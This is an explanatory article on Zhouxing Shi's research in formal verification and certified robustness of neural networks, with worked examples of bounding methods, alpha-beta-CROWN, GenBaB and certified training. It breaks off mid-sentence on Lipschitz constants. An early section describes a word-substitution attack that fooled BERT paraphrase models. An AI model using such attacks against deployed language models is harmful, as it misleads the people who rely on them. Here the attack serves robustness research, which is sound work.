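# Zhouxing Shi on certified robustness and formal verification of neural networks

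## Who Zhouxing Shi is and what a neural network verifier proves

Zhouxing Shi is a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, who works mainly on the formal verification of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many coefficients, which are adjusted during training to fit examples. Good results on those examples don't guarantee good results on other inputs, and a change to an input too small for a person to notice can alter a trained network's answer. Formal verification means trying to prove that no such failure occurs within a stated region of inputs, even though the region usually contains infinitely many of them.

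Shi received a B.Eng. from Tsinghua University in 2020 and a PhD from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2025, advised by Cho-Jui Hsieh, and joined the University of California, Riverside as an assistant professor that July. Shi's personal website lists current interests in how generative AI, verifiers and formal methods interact; the alignment of large language models; formal verification and training verifiable models for mission-critical uses; and robustness and safety more generally. Shi appears to have made no public statement on large-scale AI risk, such as the loss of human control over advanced systems. Shi's stated aims are more modest. In the outline for a fall 2025 graduate course, *Seminar in CS*, Shi distinguishes making models robust "against known manipulations" from making them verifiable to "prevent unknown failures".

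### From finding failures to ruling them out

Shi first worked on natural language processing. *A Deep Sequential Model for Discourse Parsing on Multi-Party Dialogues* (2018), written at Tsinghua with Minlie Huang, presents a model that predicts which message in a group chat responds to which, and how the two relate. Their second paper, *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (2019), relates more directly to Shi's later work. In it, Shi and Huang attacked models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It appeared in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in 2020.

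Their program changes words that the two sentences share. One pair is "What is ultimate purpose of life?" and "What is the purpose of life, if not money?" The program replaces "purpose" and "life" with "measure" and "value" in both. The new sentences are still paraphrases, but the language model BERT was 99.4% confident that the original pair matched and 85.2% confident that the new pair did not. When the sentences are unrelated, the program puts the same new words into both to mislead the model with the overlap. A second copy of BERT proposes words that fit both contexts. A beam search, which keeps only the few most damaging candidates at each step, continues until the model makes a mistake or the search reaches its step limit.

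On 1,000 pairs of questions posted on the website Quora, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 24.1%. Part of the drop probably came from rewriting that spoiled the examples. When Shi and Huang showed crowd workers 100 altered pairs that BERT had got wrong, the workers' majority verdict matched the intended label 79% of the time, against 92% for original pairs. Shi and Huang also retrained the models with altered pairs making up about a tenth of each training batch, a form of adversarial training. BERT's accuracy under a new attack rose to 66.0%, while BiMPM, an older model, improved only from 11.1% to 21.4%.

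The 66.0% is an upper bound, because it counts the pairs on which one search, with a limited number of candidates and steps, found no damaging change. A more thorough search could only lower it. Attacks cannot provide a lower bound, which would be a share of pairs that no permitted change can break. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers had many methods for generating adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) in language tasks, but had done little to verify language models. They gave the first verification method for Transformers, the architecture on which BERT is built. The paper connects the Tsinghua work to the UCLA work through its subject and its co-authors, who included both Huang and Hsieh.

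### The statement to be proved

A proof needs an exact statement. Take a network f that turns an input x, for example the brightness values of an image, into K output numbers. Choose a region C of inputs. Then write down a function s that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable, and let h(x) = s(f(x)). The property to prove is

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use this form, and it covers a good deal. In one of their applications h contains a network together with equations from the operation of an electrical grid. Their main test case, as in most of the field, is image classification. There the K outputs are scores, one for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. If c is the right class, then

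h(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − f_i(x), over all other classes i.

This is the margin between the right class's score and the highest score among the other classes. If the right class scores 2.0 and two others score 1.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.8. The network classifies the input correctly as long as the margin is positive.

The region C is usually a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs whose coordinates each differ by at most ε from those of a given input x₀. For an image, this means every pixel may become a little lighter or darker, independently of the others. A counterexample is an input in C with h(x) ≤ 0. Verification is therefore a minimisation problem. The property holds if the lowest value of h on C is above zero, and fails otherwise.

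An attack gives an upper bound on that minimum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which h falls fastest, moving back to the nearest permitted point if a step leaves the region. If it reaches a point where h is zero or negative, that point is a counterexample and refutes the property. Otherwise, the attacker knows the value of h only at the points visited, and the search may have stopped at a local minimum when h is lower elsewhere in the region.

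This happens in practice, and researchers can also cause it deliberately. For *SoundnessBench*, on which Shi is the senior author, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks containing 206 counterexamples they had chosen in advance. The training pushed each network to err at the chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded any case in which a stronger attack could still find a counterexample. In the remaining cases, a counterexample is known to exist even though those attacks find none.

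A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete enclose the network's behaviour in something simpler, prove what they can from that, and leave the remaining questions open. Complete methods end with either a proof or a counterexample, which is how *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes the early ones.

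### Why exact answers are expensive

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The activation function that verification researchers have studied most is the rectified linear unit,

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive when it is not. Once somebody fixes, for every neuron, which of the two it is, the whole network reduces to a linear function, and minimising a linear function under linear constraints is a routine task that computers do in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size). But n neurons that could go either way allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

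Katz and colleagues presented a proof in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, because every other problem in NP can be translated into them. A method that solved the problem in polynomial time for every network would therefore prove that P = NP. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and fixed mistakes in both halves of the proof, but saw no reason to doubt the result.

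The first half must show that a solution can be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange check the pattern of active and inactive neurons rather than the counterexample itself, because the counterexample's coordinates are real numbers and the original proof gave no limit on how many digits they might need. Given the pattern, the remaining problem is a linear program. The difficulty therefore lies in the on/off choices of the ReLUs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

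The second half translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about making a logical formula true, into a question about a network. Small groups of neurons act as NOT, OR and AND, and the inputs stand for truth values. Since a network accepts any real number, the construction also needs a component that forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1. The original component did not do this. Its replacement computes

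max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and at no other point. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists, and proving that there is none is the complementary question.

Verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. All these results concern the worst case, however. The *Marabou Tutorial*, written for the verifier Marabou, notes that the search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but that well-chosen shortcuts often let it finish in reasonable time.

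The methods in Shi's papers instead compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed to be at or below the minimum of h, without finding the minimum itself. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, and the property is proved. If the bound is zero or negative, the property may be false, or the bound may be too loose to prove it.

### A worked example

A network with two neurons is enough to show where the looseness comes from and how to remove it. Let

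h(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The region is a perturbation ball of radius 1 around 0. Both neurons are inactive up to x = 0, so h equals 0.1 there. Only the first neuron is active between 0 and 0.5, and h rises to 0.6. Both are active beyond 0.5, but their increases cancel, so h stays at 0.6. The minimum is therefore 0.1, and the property holds. Nobody can work this out by inspection for a network with thousands of neurons, so the verifier has to prove the property by applying fixed rules.

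**Interval bounds** are the cheapest rule. The input of the first neuron lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The input of the second lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst case combines the smallest first output with the largest second output:

0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4.

The bound is sound, since h never goes below −0.4, but it is negative, so it doesn't prove the property. It also comes from an impossible combination of outputs, because the first neuron outputs 0 only when x is at most 0, and the second outputs 0.5 only when x is 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

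**Linear relaxation** keeps that fact. If a network had no ReLUs, as Zhang (2021), in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, explains, one could multiply all its weights together into a single linear function and bound that easily. Huan Zhang, a frequent co-author of Shi's, therefore replaces each nonlinear function with two straight lines, one that stays below it and one that stays above it over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. For a ReLU whose input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

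ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is αz. According to course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, different values of the slope α between 0 and 1 give different bounding methods, all of them valid.

A lower bound on h needs the lower line for the first neuron, which h adds, and the upper line for the second, which h subtracts. With l = −1.5, u = 0.5 and z = x − 0.5, the upper line is 0.25x + 0.25. Hence

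h(x) ≥ 0.1 + αx − (0.25x + 0.25) = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its minimum on the interval is at one of the ends and equals −0.15 − |α − 0.25|. The slope α = 0 gives −0.4, which is no better than the interval bound, and α = 1 gives −0.9, which is worse. The best slope is α = 0.25, where the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15. A verifier can search freely for a good slope because a bad one makes the bound looser but still valid.

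No slope gives a bound better than −0.15, and using several lower lines at once does not help. At x = 0, the upper line is at 0.25, although the second neuron's real output is 0. The line is too high because it has to cover the whole range from −1.5 to 0.5.

**Branch-and-bound** narrows the ranges by splitting the problem into cases. In this example, it cuts the interval at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on, and recomputes both neurons' ranges in each half.

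- For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs exactly 0. The second neuron's input now runs from −1.5 to −0.5, so it is inactive as well, and h(x) = 0.1.
- For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x. The second neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and its upper line becomes 0.5x. So h(x) ≥ 0.1 + x − 0.5x = 0.1 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.1.

Both halves have a lower bound of 0.1, and together they make up the whole region, so the property is proved. The bound is also exact here. Recomputing the ranges is essential because the old line 0.25x + 0.25 for the second neuron would still have given a bound of −0.15 on each half.

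Where the interval is cut also matters. After a cut at 0, interval bounds still give −0.4 on the right half. If the cut had been at 0.5, where the second neuron switches, even interval bounds would have been enough to finish the proof. Some problems need no cut. If the constant in h had been 0.3 instead of 0.1, the linear relaxation would have given 0.05 on the whole interval, and with a constant of 0.6, interval bounds alone would have been enough.

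In a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of undecided cases. It takes one, splits the range of some neuron in two, computes a new bound for each part, discards the parts whose bound is positive and returns the others to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty. α,β-CROWN, which Shi helped develop, works this way. Hsieh (2025), in *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, describes it as branch-and-bound added to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes the bounds. For ReLU networks, the splitting always ends. Shi and colleagues note that splitting a neuron at zero makes it linear in both parts. Once a case has no undecided neurons left, a linear program that includes the conditions imposed by the splits gives the exact minimum for that case. The method is then complete, but it may have to check as many as 2ⁿ cases for n undecided neurons.

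## Computing bounds and splitting the hard cases

The only nonlinear operation in the worked example was the ReLU, which takes a single input. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that can all change at once. Shi and colleagues had to find linear bounds for these operations before they could verify a Transformer.

### Bounds for attention

A Transformer represents a sentence as a list of vectors called embeddings, one for each word. Its central operation, self-attention, uses linear maps to turn the vector at each position into three new vectors called a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. Softmax exponentiates the scores at position i and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1. The output at i is the weighted average of all the values.

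Self-attention makes verification harder in two ways. A change to one word can alter both a query and a key, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. The output at each position also depends on every input position, so the number of dependencies grows with the square of the sentence's length.

For the product, suppose that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives

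xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The same step with (x − l_x)(u_y − y) gives

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

For x in [1, 2] and y in [3, 4], the bounds are

3x + y − 3 ≤ xy ≤ 4x + y − 4.

At x = 1.5 and y = 3.5, for instance, the product is 5.25 and the bounds are 5 and 5.5. The two planes meet at x = 1 and are 1 apart at x = 2. Shi and colleagues proved that no pair of valid planes encloses a smaller volume over the rectangle. An earlier method for recurrent networks searched for such planes by gradient descent, which would be slow for a Transformer because attention contains many products. To bound x/y, the verifier first bounds 1/y and then uses the same formula to multiply by x.

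The verifier must then combine these planes across layers, working either forward or backward. Forward propagation starts at the input and gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the input. Backward propagation starts at the output and replaces each layer by linear functions of the layer before, until only the input remains. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, uses backward propagation. Backward propagation usually gives tighter bounds, because contributions that reach a neuron by several routes can cancel before the verifier relaxes that neuron. But for attention, it needs a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions.

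Shi and colleagues compute bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the forward result to go directly to the input, which reduces the number of matrices by a factor of about n for a sentence of n words. On a small model, forward propagation alone proved an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, backward propagation alone 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds.

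The main experiments used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, trained on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. The certified radius is the largest distance for which a method can prove that moving one word's embedding up to that far, in any direction, leaves the classification unchanged. The table gives averages over ten test sentences. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the classification, which is an upper limit on the true radius.

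| Data and layers | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval bounds are useless here, and the linear bounds loosen quickly with depth. On Yelp, adding two layers reduces the linear bounds from 48% of the upper limit to 7%. Shi and colleagues also simplified the models by removing the variance from layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because this tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies".

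The radii also indicate which words matter to a classifier, since a word is unimportant if its embedding can change a lot without changing the prediction. SST labels words from very negative to very positive, so a word's distance from neutral, between 0 and 2, measures its emotional strength. Over 100 sentences, the words ranked least important by certified radius had an average strength of 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those ranked least important by gradients.

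### Tighter bounds for attention

Another pair of planes bounds xy equally well. In the example, this pair is 4x + 2y − 8 ≤ xy ≤ 3x + 2y − 6. The original lower plane is exact at three corners of the rectangle but 1 too low at (2, 4), while the new one is 1 too low at (1, 3). Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two pairs in proportions that an optimiser adjusts for each product. Any mixture of two valid planes is valid, so these adjustments can't make the proof wrong.

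Liu and colleagues' method certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the 2020 method did on six-layer models. It took between 34 and 97 times as long across the models tested, and the average time on six-layer SST models rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. They compared it only with the 2020 method. The later GenBaB paper by Shi and colleagues contains the same mixture, so the gain over a current verifier is probably smaller.

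Such tuning also has a limit. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that the difficulty of certifying a single attention head comes from the product of query and key. An algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time when the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query varies and each token can move within a box. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) takes ranges for the scores from linear bounds and solves the softmax step exactly over them, but it inherits any looseness in those ranges.

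Linear bound propagation relaxes one operation at a time and adds up the worst cases, even if no single input produces them all, so the total can be too large. Ataei showed that, for the curved part of a function, no choice of slopes removes this excess in a single layer of operations. The excess is extreme for the variance in layer normalisation. In GPT-2 small, bounding the variance one coordinate at a time overstates its curved part by a factor of at least 767, which may be why removing the variance helped in 2020.

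Ataei's alternative treats a whole attention head as one optimisation problem. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN, typically 4 to 20 times tighter. But computing one bound took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, and the method covers one head rather than the whole model.

### Bounds for any network: auto_LiRPA

Until 2020, researchers derived and programmed linear bounds by hand for each architecture, as Shi and colleagues did for Transformers. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Kaidi Xu, Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues automated this work and released the result as auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). Xu, Shi and Zhang contributed equally.

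The library treats a network as a computational graph, in which each node is an input, a set of weights or an operation, and arrows show which results feed which operations. For every type of operation, it has a rule that bounds the result by linear functions of the operation's inputs. The backward algorithm uses these rules to find a lower bound on the network's output.

1. It gives the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node 0. The starting statement, that the output is at least itself, is trivially true.
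2. It takes a node and uses the rule to replace it with a linear function of its inputs. For a nonlinear operation, the sign of the coefficient determines whether the lower or the upper function applies.
3. It adds the new coefficients to those already held by the input nodes, and the constants to a running total.
4. It moves on to a node only after handling every later node that uses it, so that all contributions have arrived.
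5. It stops when only inputs and weights have nonzero coefficients, and then minimises the remaining linear function over the region.

In the worked example, x feeds two neurons, which contribute coefficients of α and −0.25, so the total coefficient of x is α − 0.25. For a perturbation ball of radius ε, the last step is to evaluate the linear function at the centre and subtract ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

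Xu and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound if each operation's rule is valid. When it stops, no intermediate operation in the graph still has a coefficient, and the linear functions enclose the output for every input in the region.

Xu and colleagues compare this to automatic differentiation, which machine-learning software uses to compute gradients for any network a programmer writes. Both go backward through the graph and need no derivation by hand. But a gradient describes the function near one point, while these bounds hold over a whole region. Relaxing a nonlinear operation also requires the range of its inputs, so the program must bound the network's intermediate values before it can bound the output. A full backward pass for each of these ranges takes a lot of computation, so auto_LiRPA can use interval bounds or forward propagation instead.

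*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) put the library to a new use, testing whether an edit that removes one skill from a Transformer preserves others. On a toy ReLU network, the radii certified with CROWN's bounds agreed with those from an exact solver. No exact solver was available for the Transformer, so the researchers used attacks to find upper limits on the radii, and no certified radius exceeded these limits.

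**Loss fusion** makes the bounds cheap enough for certified training, which trains a network on its guaranteed worst case. A network with K classes has K margins, and the earlier method bounded each of them before computing the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithm of

S = the sum of exp(−margin) over all classes.

Xu and colleagues make S the output of the graph and compute a single upper bound on it, so the amount of computation no longer grows with K. For the same margin ranges, this bound is also at least as tight, because the old method assumed the worst margin for every class at once, even if no single input produces them all.

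On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, loss fusion cut the time for one pass through the training data from 133 to 56 seconds for the ResNeXt network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training without loss fusion ran out of memory on all four networks tested. The best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 33.4% for ε = 8/255, slightly above the best earlier result in the comparison, 33.1%. On a reduced-size ImageNet with 1,000 classes, certified accuracy was only 8.7%, even for the much smaller ε = 1/255.

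**Synonym substitution** needs a different last step. Liu and colleagues note that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few real words, so a proof for the ball can have little bearing on actual sentences. Xu and colleagues instead give each word a list of permitted replacements and allow at most δ replacements per sentence. The linear bound assigns a number to every word choice, and the program must find the lowest total. It goes through the sentence word by word, recording the lowest total so far with j words replaced, for each j up to δ. At each word, it either keeps the original or uses one replacement on the synonym with the lowest number, whichever gives the lower total.

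This provides the lower bound that attacks on language models cannot give. For an ordinarily trained Transformer with 82.0% accuracy on SST, Xu and colleagues proved that 38.7% of test sentences keep their correct classification under any six substitutions, compared with 0.6% using interval bounds. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, the linear bounds could not prove this for any test sentence. Certified training raised the Transformer's proven share to 77.4%, while its ordinary accuracy fell to 78.5%.

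### What α,β-CROWN adds

The verifier α,β-CROWN improves on auto_LiRPA's basic bounds in three ways. One is to adjust the slopes of the relaxations, denoted α, by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound and narrow the ranges of values in the intermediate layers.

The β stands for multipliers that enforce the conditions created by splitting. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron of the worked example and considers the case x ≥ 0. ReLU(x) is then x, and with the original upper line for the second neuron,

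h(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.15.

Minimising this over the whole interval from −1 to 1 gives −0.9, even though x is never negative in this case. Subtracting βx, for some β ≥ 0, can tighten the bound. The bound stays valid here because βx is never negative when x ≥ 0. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.15.

The verifier can now split the second neuron too. If that neuron is active, h(x) is 0.6. If it is inactive, h(x) is 0.1 + x, and β = 1 gives a bound of 0.1, which proves the case. In the worked example, recomputing the second neuron's range gave the same result, but recomputing every neuron's range after every split would be slow in a large network. The program also tunes β by gradient ascent and can process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

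The third improvement is cutting planes, extra linear inequalities that the network's real behaviour always satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible combinations a relaxation allows. Two components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, supply them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For smaller networks, the verifier can also pass the problem to an exact solver, along with the ranges it has already computed.

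Huan Zhang, now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, leads the project. Kaidi Xu, Zhang, Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced α-CROWN in 2021, and Wang, Zhang, Xu and colleagues published β-CROWN the same year. Shi is not an author of either paper. Shi's contributions include auto_LiRPA and GenBaB, the component that extends splitting to other nonlinear functions. Ladner and colleagues list Xiangru Zhong as student lead of the 2026 competition team, which did not include Shi.

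### Splitting beyond ReLU: GenBaB

A sine curve, unlike a ReLU, never becomes exactly linear when the verifier splits it, so each split can only tighten the relaxation. The verifier must also choose where to split. One neuron may feed several nonlinear operations, as in an LSTM, where the same value enters both a product and an S-shaped function. GenBaB, which Shi and Qirui Jin developed as equal contributors with Zhang and others, therefore splits the neuron's range, which can tighten the relaxation of every operation that uses the neuron.

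The program looks for the cutting point that gives the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the cut. It computes these points in advance for a fine grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest range, or cuts in the middle if the table has no usable entry. The table is built once for each model, which took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes.

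Choosing the neuron is harder, since computing a new bound for every candidate would take too long. GenBaB estimates these bounds instead. During the first bound computation, it stores linear bounds that express each candidate neuron directly in terms of the input. To evaluate a split, it updates only the relaxations immediately after the neuron, then uses the stored bounds to go straight to the input. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops one layer earlier and discards the remaining linear terms.

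Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. They first removed problems that plain CROWN could already prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest. The results below are therefore success rates on hard cases, not the share of all images that the verifier can prove. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons, GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and ViT-1-6 is an image Transformer with one layer and six attention heads.

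| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| GeLU, 4×100 | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| LSTM with 32 neurons | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| ViT-1-6 | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Power-grid benchmark | 16 | 22 | 22 |

In the power-grid benchmark, a network receives electricity demands and proposes how to run the power plants. The properties concern whether the plan respects generation limits and balances supply and demand. An attack refuted one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22.

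In an ablation, Shi and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The choice of neuron mattered most on the sine network, where splitting with an adapted BaBSR rule and cuts in the middle proved 9 problems. Choosing neurons with the shortcut estimate raised this to 56, and adding the table of cutting points raised it to 60. The pattern didn't hold on a GeLU network with four layers of 500 neurons, where the three versions proved 39, 36 and 39.

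Most of the large gain on ViT-1-6 comes from splitting ReLUs. The network also contains products and divisions, but splitting only the ReLUs proved 70 problems, compared with 72 for GenBaB. On the power-grid benchmark, ReLU splitting with the shortcut estimate proved 21 of the 22.

How much splitting helps also depends on the initial bounds. On a nine-layer sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 100 cases with or without GenBaB, although attacks had ruled out only 8. Shi and colleagues attribute this to very loose initial bounds, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness.

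## Training networks and controllers that can be verified

Ordinary training rewards a network for its answers on the training examples, and nothing in it keeps a verifier's bounds tight. Interval bounds loosen quickly because, as in the worked example, they ignore connections between neurons. For a layer with weight matrix W, the widths of the output ranges are

|W| × (the widths of the input ranges),

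where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Positive and negative weights that cancel on real inputs therefore add up in the bound, and the next layer widens the ranges again. Linear relaxation and splitting recover some of the loss, but not always enough. Certified training changes the network itself, so that even cheap bounds can prove something about it.

### Training on the worst case

The training loss L measures how wrong the network is on an example x with correct class y. Robust training minimises the average over all examples of

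max L(f(x + d), y), over all changes d of at most ε in each coordinate.

Computing this maximum exactly at every training step would take far too long. Adversarial training estimates it with an attack, and the estimate can be too low. Certified training instead uses gradient descent to lower a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum, usually computed from interval bounds.

Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, but the early methods needed many steps. Training that started at the full ε tended to diverge or get stuck at a useless solution. Researchers therefore started at ε = 0 and raised it slowly, a phase they call warmup. Xu and colleagues spent 900 of their 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on warmup.

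Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, identified two reasons why training needed such a long warmup. Shi and Yihan Wang contributed equally to the paper. The first reason is that the bounds explode before training has even begun. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs, the average width of the ranges grows in that layer by a factor of

(n/2) × (the average size of a weight).

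The n in the factor comes from summing over n inputs, and the ReLU halves the width on average. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose random starting weights, the factor is √n/4. One layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron, which makes the factor 45. They draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

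The second reason is that training switches too many neurons off. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the perturbation ball outputs zero, so its interval bounds are exact. Training can tighten the bounds by making more neurons inactive, but those neurons contribute nothing to the classification and pass no gradient back.

Batch normalisation helps with this by shifting and rescaling each neuron's input so that its mean and variance over a batch of examples stay stable, which keeps more neurons near the point where they switch. Earlier certified training had left it out of some layers, and Shi and colleagues added it to all of them. They also added two penalties during warmup. One applies when the ranges in a layer become much wider than those at the input, and the other when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both fade to zero as ε reaches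 its target.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Verified error is the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, so it equals 100% minus certified accuracy. The two 160-epoch rows are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Epochs | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (2018) | 3,200 | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 3,200 | 54.02% | 66.94% |
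| Xu and colleagues (2020) | 2,000 | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| Interval bounds, batch normalisation in every layer | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Shi and colleagues, all changes | 160 | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Their best run had a verified error of 65.03%. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, roughly a twentieth of the computation that Xu and colleagues used. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, 80 epochs of training gave a verified error of 82.36%, compared with an earlier best of 84.14% after 800 epochs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 70 epochs at ε = 0.4 gave 10.82%, compared with 12.06% after 200 epochs.

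Much of the improvement came from batch normalisation. With 160 epochs of training and no changes, the verified error was 69.43%. Batch normalisation in every layer reduced it to 67.01%, about the level that CROWN-IBP had reached in 3,200 epochs. Adding only the new initialisation to this raised the error slightly, to 67.63%, but when the two penalties were also used, the initialisation lowered it from 66.34% to 65.58%.

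*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gave the first analysis of when training on interval bounds is guaranteed to converge. The guarantee requires conditions on the perturbation that the analysis of ordinary training does not.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers still use the 2021 settings as a baseline, for example in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), but newer networks have achieved better results. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks from a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

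| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

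At ε = 8/255, the best run by Shi and colleagues in 2021 had a standard accuracy of 48.94% and a certified accuracy of 34.97%. The 2026 CNN-7's standard accuracy is about 8 points higher, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher. Even that half point may overstate the improvement, since Shi and colleagues tested their network with interval bounds alone, and α,β-CROWN might have certified a higher accuracy for it.

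Training networks to be verifiable still greatly reduces their standard accuracy. CNN-7's standard accuracy drops by 26 points between ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. A stronger verifier would hardly improve certified accuracy at 8/255, because only 1.34% of the checks timed out. Even if all of those images were robust, certified accuracy would be only 36.83%. Therefore, for at least a fifth of the test images, the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies a nearby image.

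At ε = 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but 14.33% of its checks timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so it is not yet known which is more robust. Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, and those checks took about 35 days of computing time.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best results at ε = 8/255 come from methods based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change. The networks in this benchmark do not match those results.

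### Local Lipschitz constants

The local Lipschitz constant of a network f on a region C is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂ in C,

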